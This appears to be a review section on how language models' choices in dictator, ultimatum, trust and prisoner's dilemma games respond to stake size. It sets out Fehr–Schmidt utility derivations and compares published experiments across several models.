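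In the same task, the prompt also told the model to "maximize your payoff", which in a dictator game is an instruction to keep all the money. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) avoids such an instruction by telling its simulated players only that each coin will be worth 0.1 "real-world dollar" after the experiment. It cites work by Kitadai and colleagues, whose simulated ultimatum games came closer to human results when the prompt named a payment but did not tell the players to maximise profit.

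### Is a stated stake only a frame?

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the question of what models' choices are evidence of when the models stand in for human subjects. A sceptic could argue that if no money is paid, a $100 game and a $100,000 game have the same payoff of zero. The two games would then differ only in wording, so an experiment comparing them would test the effect of framing rather than stake size.

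This seems right as a claim about what the model stands to gain, but there is still a reason to distinguish stake size from framing. The amount is part of the game the prompt describes, and a larger amount can be a sensible reason to share differently, because each percentage point is worth more. Renaming "cooperate" to "Option B" leaves the game unchanged, so it gives nobody a comparable reason to play differently. If a model answers as a person in the described situation would, it could therefore respond to the amount without making a mistake.

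Imaginary stakes are worth studying in language models because deployed agents also encounter real sums as text. An agent that pays invoices encounters money only as figures in its prompt. If adding three zeros to a sum changes how a model splits it, the same tendency could affect real payments once someone connects the model to an account. When people answer a questionnaire about imaginary money, the prospect of becoming richer or poorer is missing, and that prospect matters to them. Its absence makes no difference to a model unless training has given the model some interest in money that only a credible offer would bring into play.

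This reply justifies studying stated stakes, but it doesn't show that laboratory results will hold in a bank. The text of a game may have little in common with the text of a job. A payment agent will rarely read "You have $1,000. Decide how much to give to another player." It is more likely to read a client's instructions, a balance and a long email from a supplier, with the $1,000 mentioned somewhere among them.

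## Larger sums in dictator, ultimatum and trust games

An agent that gives a supplier half of a disputed $1,000 might also give half of a disputed $100,000, or it might be more careful with the larger sum. One well-known economic theory of fairness predicts the same share whatever the sum, so it is a useful baseline for judging models' choices.

### A theory in which the sum makes no difference

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people want money but also dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose player *i* gets *x*ᵢ and the other player gets *x*ⱼ. Player *i*'s satisfaction is then

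*U* = *x*ᵢ − α(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) when *i* gets less than the other

*U* = *x*ᵢ − β(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) when *i* gets at least as much

*LLM economicus?* (2024) fits this formula to language models' choices in the ultimatum game and calls α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. With β = 0.3, being $10 ahead of the other player lowers a player's utility as much as losing $3 would.

Take a dictator with endowment *E* who gives away a share *s*, up to one half. The dictator keeps (1 − *s*)*E*, which is (1 − 2*s*)*E* more than the recipient gets, so

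*U* = (1 − *s*)*E* − β(1 − 2*s*)*E* = *E* × [1 − β − (1 − 2β)*s*]

The dictator does best by giving nothing if β is below one half, because the bracket then shrinks as *s* grows, and by giving half if β is above one half, because the bracket then grows with *s*. Giving more than half would cost the dictator money and leave them with less than the recipient, so nobody in this theory does it. The endowment *E* multiplies the whole bracket, so it doesn't change which share is best.

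The same thing happens with an ultimatum responder who gets an offer of less than half. Accepting brings *sE* but leaves the responder (1 − 2*s*)*E* behind, while rejecting brings zero to both. The responder accepts if

*E* × [*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)] ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the lowest acceptable share is a quarter, which is $2.50 out of $10 or $25,000 out of $100,000. But people tend to accept smaller shares of larger sums.

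The theory also allows a dictator to give only nothing or half, but many people give 20 or 30 percent. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) avoids this restriction by replacing the amount *x* with ln(*x* + 1), so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Applying this function to both players' amounts in the guilt formula makes the best gift β*E* + 2β − 1 (as long as that is positive and β is below one half). For β = 0.3, that is $2.60 out of $10 and $29.60 out of $100, or 26 and 29.6 percent. A fair-minded player can therefore have a reason to give a different share as the sum grows, and a model that does so isn't necessarily making a mistake.

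### Dictators

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game with eight models from eight companies. They started with $10 and the system message "You are a helpful assistant," then changed either the amount, the unit or the system message, with eight versions of each. To avoid relying on one phrasing, they wrote ten neutral wordings of the task by hand and used each ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model and version.

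Most of the models usually split the money evenly. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts when β is above one half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away more than half, which the formula rules out at any stake. Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined than the others to keep the money.

Gemini gave a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people give a slightly smaller one. But Gemini may not have been responding to the value of the money. It gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two are the same currency. Some of the eight amounts also had 10 or 20 decimal places, so the amounts differed in appearance as well as size.

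The short system messages made little difference, except to Mixtral. Einwiller and colleagues also tried longer ones like those companies use in their chatbots. DeepSeek's system message made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's had no significant effect. They tested the longer messages only at $10, so the results don't show whether such messages change how a model responds to larger sums.

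Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, isolate the effect of stake size more cleanly. They took the instructions from Andersen and colleagues' experiment in Indian villages, adapted them for a dictator game as well, and gave them to ten models. The stake ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered about 300 times per stake in each game. They kept the original advice to offer as little as possible and added similar advice to the dictator game. The average gifts are therefore weak evidence of how generous these models are without that advice, but comparisons between stakes are fair because the advice was present at every stake.

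DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator at any stake. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share they gave changed nonlinearly with the stake. The other five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators than they offered as ultimatum proposers, which is odd because only a proposer's offer can be refused.

Rounding is a separate problem with small sums. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses dictator pots of $5 to $15 and allows only whole dollars. A player who wants an even split but rounds down gives $2 out of $5 (40 percent) and $7 out of $15 (47 percent). The share given rises with the stake even though the player wants an even split both times.

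### One unit out of four, or out of ten

Rounding matters even more when researchers try to estimate a responder's envy. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play the ultimatum game with pools of 2 to 10 units and whole-number offers, repeating each version 100 times. They defined the responder's threshold as the lowest offer the model accepted more than half the time, which was close to 1. From this they estimated a single envy parameter, α, of 0.454, below the range of 0.6 to 1.0 that they give as typical for people.

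A single α can't describe the same threshold in every pool. If a responder is just willing to accept 1 unit out of *N*, then

1/*N* = α/(1 + 2α), so α = 1/(*N* − 2)

This gives α = 0.5 for a pool of 4 but 0.125 for a pool of 10, because one unit is a quarter of the first pool and a tenth of the second. With Corazzini and colleagues' estimate of α = 0.454, the lowest acceptable share is about 24 percent. A player with this α would accept an offer of 1 from a pool of 4 but refuse anything below 3 from a pool of 10.

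The whole-number offers also mean that these values of α are only upper limits. A player with any α between 0 and 0.125 would accept 1 unit in all of these pools. The simplest explanation is that Gemma accepted any positive offer. If so, it showed little or no envy, and the 0.454 figure makes it look more like a human responder than it was.

The estimate of β, 0.542, is easier to explain. It is well above the human range of 0.2 to 0.3, and a player with β just over one half should offer an even split. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female identities, Gemma's average offers were between 46 and 48 percent.

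Having a smallest unit for offers can also make them appear to depend on the stake. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1's most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, which is 5 percent of 20 rupees but 0.5 percent of 200. This may explain why the average share it offered was flat except at the lowest stake.

### Ultimatum offers from $10 to $10,000

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a user, and the other player was either a person or another AI, which made four versions for each sum. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the lowest share they would accept or advise the user to accept. The table gives the straight-line estimates, averaged over the four versions, with shares in percent and changes in percentage points for each tenfold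 increase in the sum.

| Model | Offer at $10 | Change in offer | Lowest acceptable share at $10 | Change in lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 40.5 | −5.1 | 23.7 | −6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.6 | +5.7 | 20.4 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.1 | +0.3 (not significant) | 0.2 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.4 | −13.2 | 43.2 | −4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | −9.3 | 5.9 | +2.7 |
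| Mistral 7B | 70.4 | −5.5 | 46.1 | +0.4 (not significant) |

Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Llama 3.2 3B's offer fell the most, from 83 percent of $10 to about 44 percent of $10,000, whereas people's offers barely change. Three models became willing to accept a smaller share, as people do. GPT-5 mini is the only model that fits Fehr and Schmidt's prediction in both roles, because it is almost entirely selfish.

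The very high offers don't seem to come from expecting an unusually demanding responder. Mistral would accept about 46 percent of $10, yet it offered 70 percent. Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for reasons, which often described rejection as the main risk. In one answer, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to an AI responder to make acceptance more likely. An even split would usually have been safe enough, and a written reason may not reflect how the model arrived at the number.

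These averages also don't show that the same model can react to larger sums in opposite ways. When Gemma played for itself against another AI, its estimated offer fell from 50 percent of $10 to 5 percent of $10,000. When it advised a user who was playing against an AI, its offer rose from roughly nothing to 86 percent. The overall increase of 5.7 points per tenfold step describes neither case, and a researcher who had used only one of these prompts could have concluded that larger sums make Gemma either much less generous or much more so. DeepSeek's offers fell from 54 percent to 6 percent when it played for itself against an AI, but hardly changed in the other three versions.

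Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum results are just as mixed. Eight of the ten models raised and lowered their offers as the stake grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offer at every step, and it offered 2 percent on average. At stakes up to 20,000 rupees, GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent on average and DeepSeek-R1 4 percent, compared with 19 percent for the villagers. A regression line still slopes down for most of the models, though less steeply than for the villagers. The changes in the table above also call for some caution, because a line can slope down even when the offers rise and fall. For five of Araujo and Uhlig's six models, the sum alone accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in offers.

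Polachek and colleagues also varied the models' savings while keeping the sum to divide the same, telling them that they had either no money or 493 rupees before the game. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less when they had 493 rupees, and the difference was substantial for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth among the villagers.

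Many other ultimatum studies use the same sum throughout, so they can't show the effect of larger stakes. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, for example, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,700 games, all with $10. Wang and colleagues multiplied the stake by 10, 100 and 1,000, but in their 25-round allocation task, which has no second player and so doesn't test fairness.

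### Trust with more money at risk

If we multiply the endowment in a trust game by ten, every possible payoff grows tenfold. A Fehr–Schmidt investor who expects the same share back should therefore send the same share. The closest thing to a test is by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*. They wrote twelve prompts about sharing or investing money and used each one with a budget of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means sending the whole budget or choosing to cooperate. These are the average scores when the models answered without any earlier conversation:

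| Model | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 79.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.3 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

Gemini's score falls a lot, GPT-4o's falls only at the highest budget, and DeepSeek's falls and then recovers. Each score averages one answer to each of twelve prompts at temperature 0, so a single prompt can move it by up to 8.3 points. GPT-4o's drop is no larger than that, and three prompts switching from full trust to none would produce a drop as large as Gemini's.

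Most of the twelve prompts aren't trust games, either. In two of them, the model can send money to a partner who may give back up to two or five times as much. The rest include a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma, joint investments and three loans at 10 percent interest, so Gemini's lower score might come from lending less, cooperating less or trusting less. Buyl and colleagues also tried to build trust before the game, for example by having the two models chat. At higher budgets, the chat made DeepSeek invest significantly less than it did without one.

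The other trust studies keep the endowment fixed. No study here isolates the effect of stake size in the trust game, so it is still unclear how much more or less a model would send if it had $100,000 instead of $100.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) shows how much trust can vary while the stake stays the same. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, which were then tripled. The study compared chatbots from late 2023 and early 2024 (ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard) with 82 women from an earlier experiment. In a single round, the models and people all sent about half. As receivers, the models returned between 23 and 32 percent of what they had, compared with 17 percent for people.

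In six-round games, ChatGPT-4 returned 51 percent in the first round, compared with 34 percent for people and between 17 and 21 percent for Bard and Claude. The models also responded much less to what their partners did. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more of what they had, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly changed theirs, and Claude sent slightly less. A sender who doesn't learn from a partner's behaviour could lose a great deal over several rounds if the sums were large.

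Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, tested this kind of learning directly. Models played ten rounds, with $10 in each, against a program that returned a fixed share (0, 50 or 100 percent) of the tripled amount. A sender facing the 50 percent program could finish with $150 by sending everything, since each $10 came back as $15. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged $100 against this program, which is two thirds of the maximum and the same amount it would have kept by sending nothing. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 percent of the maximum, and its written reasoning included the idea of testing the partner with a small amount first. When told to seek risk instead, OpenAI's o3-mini sent everything, even to the program that returned nothing. This instruction cut its average result against that program from 100 percent of the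 possible profit to zero, although the endowment was the same.

### The size of the stake and the price of giving

A dictator with a larger endowment has more money to divide, but it still costs $1 to give the recipient $1. Some experiments change that cost by multiplying the gift. If the recipient gets *m* dollars for each dollar the dictator gives up, the price of giving the recipient $1 is 1/*m* dollars. For example, an employer who matches a worker's donations to charity halves the worker's price of giving, whereas doubling the worker's bonus raises the stake.

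Fehr and Schmidt's theory treats these two changes very differently. If a dictator gives up *x* out of *E*, the dictator keeps *E* − *x* and the recipient gets *mx*. Each extra dollar given costs $1 and narrows the gap between them by 1 + *m* dollars, which is worth β(1 + *m*) to the dictator. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

β > 1/(1 + *m*)

and it continues until both have the same amount, at *x* = *E*/(1 + *m*). The endowment doesn't appear in the condition, but the multiplier does. A player with β = 0.3 gives nothing out of $100 or $100,000 when *m* is 1, and a fifth of either sum when *m* is 4.

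A multiplier can also help explain why a model gives half. Dodivers and Rafai, in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, added one to Brookins and DeBacker's experiment, in which GPT-3.5 tended to give away half its money. The model may have been trying to be fair, or it may have picked 50 just because it is the obvious number in the middle. The table shows how much of $100 a dictator would give up when pursuing different aims.

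| Dictator's aim | Recipient gets $0.25 per dollar given | Recipient gets $1 | Recipient gets $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number in the prompt | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Make both payoffs equal | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| Make the total as large as possible | $0 | Any amount | $100 |

In the standard dictator game, a model that halves the endowment gives the same amount as one that equalises the payoffs, whatever the stake. Either rule could therefore explain the steady even splits that Einwiller and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Larger endowments can't distinguish the two rules, but an experiment could do so by varying how much the recipient receives for each dollar the model gives.

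*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the multipliers in the table. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that differed depending on whether the prompt called the model "generous" or "selfish". Pushing the activity in the generous direction increased gifts at both multipliers, and pushing it the other way reduced them. This suggests that the same patterns influence gifts at different prices of giving, but it doesn't show how the price affects a gift.

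Llama's choices in the trust game show how hard it can be to isolate the effect of the price of giving. With $100, it gave away 46.4 percent on average as dictator but sent only 16.4 percent as investor, even though the amount sent would triple. Tripling lowers the price of giving, which might explain part of the drop, since an investor who wanted equal payoffs and expected nothing back would send only $25. But the other player could also return money to the investor, and the two prompts described that player differently. Buyl and colleagues' two trust prompts, with returns of up to two and five times the amount sent, have a similar problem. The larger multiple raises both the total the players could end up with and the possible return on each dollar sent, so comparing the prompts would not isolate the effect of a larger stake.

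## Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma

In games about dividing money, a fair-minded player can have a reason to give a different share as the sum grows. The prisoner's dilemma allows a stricter test, because multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number gives a player who cares only about those payoffs no reason to choose differently. Any change in a model's choices must then come from something else.

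### Why the scale factor should not matter

Call the multiplier the scale factor, λ, and suppose the other player cooperates with probability *p*. Then

expected payoff from cooperating = *p*R + (1 − *p*)S

expected payoff from defecting = *p*T + (1 − *p*)P

advantage of defecting = *p*(T − R) + (1 − *p*)(P − S)

Multiplying every payoff by a positive λ also multiplies the expected advantage of defecting by λ. The sign of that advantage stays the same, so the better action doesn't change, whatever the probability *p* that the other player cooperates. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the advantage is 1 + *p*. At λ = 10 it is 10 + 10*p*, which still favours defection.

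Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number λ doesn't change either player's best reply to the other, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. Preferences between gambles also stay the same, since every expected value is multiplied by λ. In repeated play, the ranking of plans is unchanged because each plan's total payoff is multiplied by λ.

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that multiplying payoffs by a positive factor preserves best replies in games with any number of players, even if the factor differs between players. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs, or an amount that depends only on what the others do, also preserves best replies because the player can't affect what is added. Tewolde's main result is that no other way of transforming the payoffs one by one preserves the best replies in every game. Squaring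 them, for example, leaves defection dominant in the textbook prisoner's dilemma but changes the best replies in some other games.

The proof requires everything the player cares about to grow in proportion to the payoffs. Suppose a player also gets a fixed satisfaction from cooperating, worth 3 points. In the textbook game, defecting gains at most 2 points, so this player cooperates. At λ = 10, defecting gains at least 10 points, so the same player defects. Fehr–Schmidt guilt doesn't cause this problem, because it is proportional to the gap between the players' payoffs and therefore grows with them. A language model's prompt contains a good deal that doesn't grow with the payoffs, such as the story and the persona instruction.

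The proof also assumes that the player picks the better action however small the advantage. A selfish but careless player might choose almost at random when very little is at stake and defect reliably when the stakes are high. Such a player's cooperation rate would fall from near 50 percent at a tiny λ towards zero as λ grows. Han and colleagues calculated a similar effect in a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. Players who always defect made up 27 percent of it at λ = 0.01 and practically all of it at λ = 100.

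### Scale and ratio

Raising only the temptation payoff is a different experiment, because it changes the payoffs relative to one another. A common index of how much a prisoner's dilemma favours cooperation is

(R − P) / (T − S)

The cooperation index is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 2/5 = 0.4. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor λ doesn't change the index, so it is also 0.4 for 50, 30, 10 and 0. If only the temptation payoff T rises, from 5 to 10, the index falls to 0.2.

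A selfish player who meets the other only once should defect in all of these games. The ratios matter in repeated play with no fixed end. Suppose there is always a probability δ of another round, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again. Cooperating throughout brings R/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting brings T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

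δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here λ cancels again. The table compares several games, with Han and colleagues' penalties written as negative payoffs.

| T, R, P, S | Index | Lowest δ that makes cooperation worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 10, 3, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 0, −2, −6, −10 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

With T = 10, players need a much better chance of meeting again for cooperation to be worthwhile. They would also do better by taking turns exploiting each other (5 points a round on average) than by always cooperating (3 points). If a model cooperates less in this game than in the textbook one, it may be responding to the stronger incentive to defect. The last row has the same index as the first but a lower threshold, so the index doesn't capture everything about a game either.

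### The same game at ten scales

Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by ten values of λ (0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000) and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The original penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 became 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at the smallest scale and 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 at the largest.

Five models played copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each player had either the cooperative or the selfish persona instruction, which made four pairings, counting order. Each pairing was played ten times, giving 40 games for each model, language and scale. In total, there were 10,000 ten-round games and 200,000 decisions. The table gives the cooperation rates in percent, and its last column is the unweighted average of the five models.

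| λ | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41 | 44 | 79 | 48 | 27 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 54 | 69 | 49 | 44 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 64 | 87 | 46 | 82 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 60 | 80 | 43 | 63 | 58 |
| 1 | 45 | 58 | 77 | 42 | 81 | 61 |
| 2 | 44 | 64 | 71 | 43 | 91 | 63 |
| 5 | 42 | 68 | 70 | 42 | 86 | 62 |
| 10 | 44 | 63 | 75 | 42 | 88 | 62 |
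| 100 | 41 | 66 | 73 | 40 | 65 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 65 | 68 | 41 | 87 | 60 |
| **Range (points)** | **8.1** | **24.3** | **19.0** | **9.5** | **63.6** | **15.4** |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at λ = 0.01 and the most cooperative at λ = 2, so its rank in a benchmark that used only one scale would depend on the scale chosen. Its cooperation rose as the penalties grew, whereas the careless selfish player's would fall. Qwen's cooperation fell slightly, but it levelled off at about 40 percent instead of approaching zero.

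The range is the highest rate minus the lowest, so chance variation would put it above zero even if λ made no difference. Han and colleagues used a permutation test to see how large a range chance could produce. They shuffled the scale labels among whole games thousands of times, recalculating the range after each shuffle. The strictest version shuffled labels only within sets of ten matched games, one from each scale. About 0.2 percent of 10,000 shuffles gave a range as large as the real one for Claude, and none did for the other four models. Chance therefore can't easily explain any of the five ranges, but it probably inflates the smaller ones, and λ's true effect on Claude's overall rate may be less than 8 points.

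### Why the average describes no model

The average cooperation rate varies by 15.4 points across the ten scales, while the five models' individual ranges average 24.9 points. The average is flatter because the models peak at different scales, so their changes partly cancel out. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano both cooperated more as λ rose from its lowest values, and their rates across the ten scales have a correlation of 0.85. Qwen's rates moved the other way and have a correlation of −0.71 with Grok's. Six of the ten pairs of models have a negative correlation.

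Grok accounts for much of the variation in the average. The average of the other four models varies by only 6 points, even though GPT-5.4 Nano varies by 24 and Gemini by 19. Running more games would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't describe any of the models.

Each model's overall cooperation rate is an average across languages, and cooperation can rise with the stakes in one language while falling in another. Between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rose from 45 to 86 percent in English and fell from 75 to 55 percent in French. Grok had the largest range in a single language, cooperating in 14 percent of decisions in English at λ = 0.01 and nearly all at λ = 10.

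The Chinese and Arabic prompts call the outcomes penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this mistake because it was in the published templates they used. A model that took the instruction to mean getting the largest numbers would choose Option B, which counts as cooperation. The wording is the same at every scale, so it can't by itself create a difference between scales, but it may affect how a model responds to larger numbers. The mistake also makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The scale effect doesn't depend on these two languages, since Grok's range was 54 points in French and 74 in Vietnamese.

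### Most of the change comes at small scales

In the table, every model's choices varied more below λ = 1 than above it, even though payoffs increase a hundredfold below that point and a thousandfold above it.

| Model | Range from λ = 0.01 to 1 (points) | Range from λ = 1 to 1,000 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.8 | 9.2 |
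| Qwen3 235B | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.1 | 25.6 |

This would be strange if the models were responding to how serious the penalties are. *More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same group, describes the penalties as years in prison. At λ = 0.01, they run from nothing to about five weeks. At λ = 1,000, every penalty except zero is longer than a human life. A person might reasonably regard 2,000 and 10,000 years as the same sentence, which would make mutual cooperation no better than mutual defection. So a person has a better reason to play differently at the top of the range than at the bottom, where the models changed most.

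Stake size also affected *Golden Balls* contestants most when the stakes were small, but they cooperated less as the jackpot grew from trivial to serious, whereas Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more. This may be because the models handle decimals such as 0.06 differently from whole numbers.

### When "selfish" players cooperate more

The persona instructions had a surprising effect at sub-unit stakes, where no penalty in the prompt is larger than 1. That is the case at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.25, the largest penalty is 2.5. Half of the players had each instruction, so the rate for each group follows from the overall rate and the difference between the groups, both of which Han and colleagues report. These are the cooperation rates in percent on either side of the boundary:

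| Model | "Cooperative" at λ = 0.1 | "Cooperative" at λ = 0.25 | "Selfish" at λ = 0.1 | "Selfish" at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 47 | 50 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 49 | 65 | 59 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 41 | 93 | 98 | 81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 5 | 96 | 86 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23 | 68 | 65 | 95 |

At λ = 0.1, Gemini players told to be selfish cooperated almost all the time, while those told to be cooperative did so less than half the time. At λ = 0.25 and every larger scale, the players told to be cooperative cooperated more. Claude followed the same pattern. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the instruction had the opposite of its intended effect when λ was below 1 and little effect at larger scales.

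Claude's small overall range is therefore misleading. Its average rate was nearly the same at these two scales (38 and 37 percent) only because a 21-point rise among the "cooperative" players offset a 23-point fall among the "selfish" players. A developer who tells Claude to be cooperative could get the opposite result just by stating the penalties in larger units, which makes the numbers smaller.

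At all ten scales, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Across the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated in 7 percent of decisions when told to be cooperative and 80 percent when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that the story is ambiguous. A prisoner can cooperate with a partner in crime by staying silent or with the police by confessing, and the scoring counts only silence as cooperation. This ambiguity could explain a reversal at every scale, but not why Claude and Gemini switched between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, since the story was the same at both.

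The reversal did not appear in a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Han and colleagues reported separately because Google offered it only as a preview that could change or disappear. Its "cooperative" players cooperated at least 55 points more often than its "selfish" ones at every scale. Its overall range was 7.2 points, the smallest of the six.

### How scaling affects ten rounds of play

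Very different patterns of play can produce the same cooperation rate, so Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten moves with four simple strategies. One always cooperates, and another always defects. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift also starts by cooperating, then repeats its last move if the other player has just cooperated and switches otherwise.

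Some models' play was more likely to match exactly one of these strategies at small scales. The share of Claude's records that did so was 20 percent at λ = 0.01 and under 5 percent at every scale from 0.25 upwards. Qwen's share fell from 77 percent at the smallest scale to 42 percent at the largest, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share rose.

Many records match none of the strategies, or more than one. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, are consistent with three of the four. Han and colleagues used a small neural network to choose the closest label for these records. Across the five main models, the share labelled as always defecting fell from 44 percent at λ = 0.01 to 28 percent at λ = 1,000, the opposite of what happens in the population that copies success. Most of the drop came from Grok, where the share fell from 67 to 9 percent, and GPT-5.4 Nano, where it fell from 46 to 18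 percent. The share rose slightly for the other three models.

The labels for the other two strategies are less reliable. About 95 percent of the records labelled tit-for-tat, and 97 percent of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift, don't fit any of the four strategies exactly. A change in the share of records with either label means that play looked more like one strategy than another, but it isn't good evidence that a model was following either.

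Much of the scale effect was already present in the first round, before either player had seen the other move. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 percentage points across the scales, Gemini 3.5's by 37 and Claude's by 18. In the remaining nine rounds, their cooperation varied by 62, 19 and 9 points. The first-round figures come from fewer decisions, so chance inflates them more. The numbers in the prompt must therefore affect the opening move directly.

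An early difference can then last because the models tended to repeat their previous moves. Han and colleagues measured how much a player's chance of cooperating rose if it had cooperated in the last round, and how much it rose if its partner had. For Grok, the increases were 69 and 19 percentage points. All five models responded more to their own last move, although for Claude the difference was small (29 points against 24).

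### Earlier tests and a conflicting result

Han and colleagues reran part of their experiment, using Gemini 3.5 at four scales from 0.1 to 1. The new rates were within 4 points of the old ones, so at least for this model, the differences between scales are not specific to one run.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, at λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, with prompts in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no clear pattern. In Vietnamese at the smallest scale, Claude's choices seemed aimed at maximizing its own penalties. The paper swaps two of the penalties it lists for λ = 0.1, which would make cooperation the dominant action. This is probably a misprint,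 since *More at Stake* prints them correctly.

*More at Stake* extended the test to five languages and 1,800 games. The share of players labelled as always defecting roughly halved as λ rose from 0.1 to 10, but the overall association between scale and strategy was weak, at 0.065 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. All three studies found that scale matters and that its effect depends on the model. But they all used the same prompt framework, so they don't show whether the effect would hold with a different prompt.

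*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) used a different prompt and got a different result. Multiplying all the payoffs did not qualitatively change the models' decisions, but raising only the benefits of cooperation did. The models played a single round after reading how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent.

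This is what we would expect from a model that calculates expected payoffs. In their written reasoning, models often treated the similarity score *b* as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating then brings *b*R + (1 − *b*)S and defecting brings P, so cooperation is better if

*b* > (P − S) / (R − S)

Multiplying every payoff by λ leaves this threshold where it is, and raising only R lowers it.

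The two results may be compatible. Kundu and colleagues sampled each decision ten times, which is too few to detect changes as small as Claude's or Qwen's in Han and colleagues' experiment. Most models always defected at low similarity and always cooperated at high similarity, so a modest effect of λ could appear only at intermediate similarity. Kundu and colleagues also used one round instead of ten. The set-up mattered far more than λ for Claude Haiku 4.5, which both studies tested. It defected almost every time in Kundu and colleagues' game when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but cooperated in 42 percent of its decisions in Han and colleagues' experiment.

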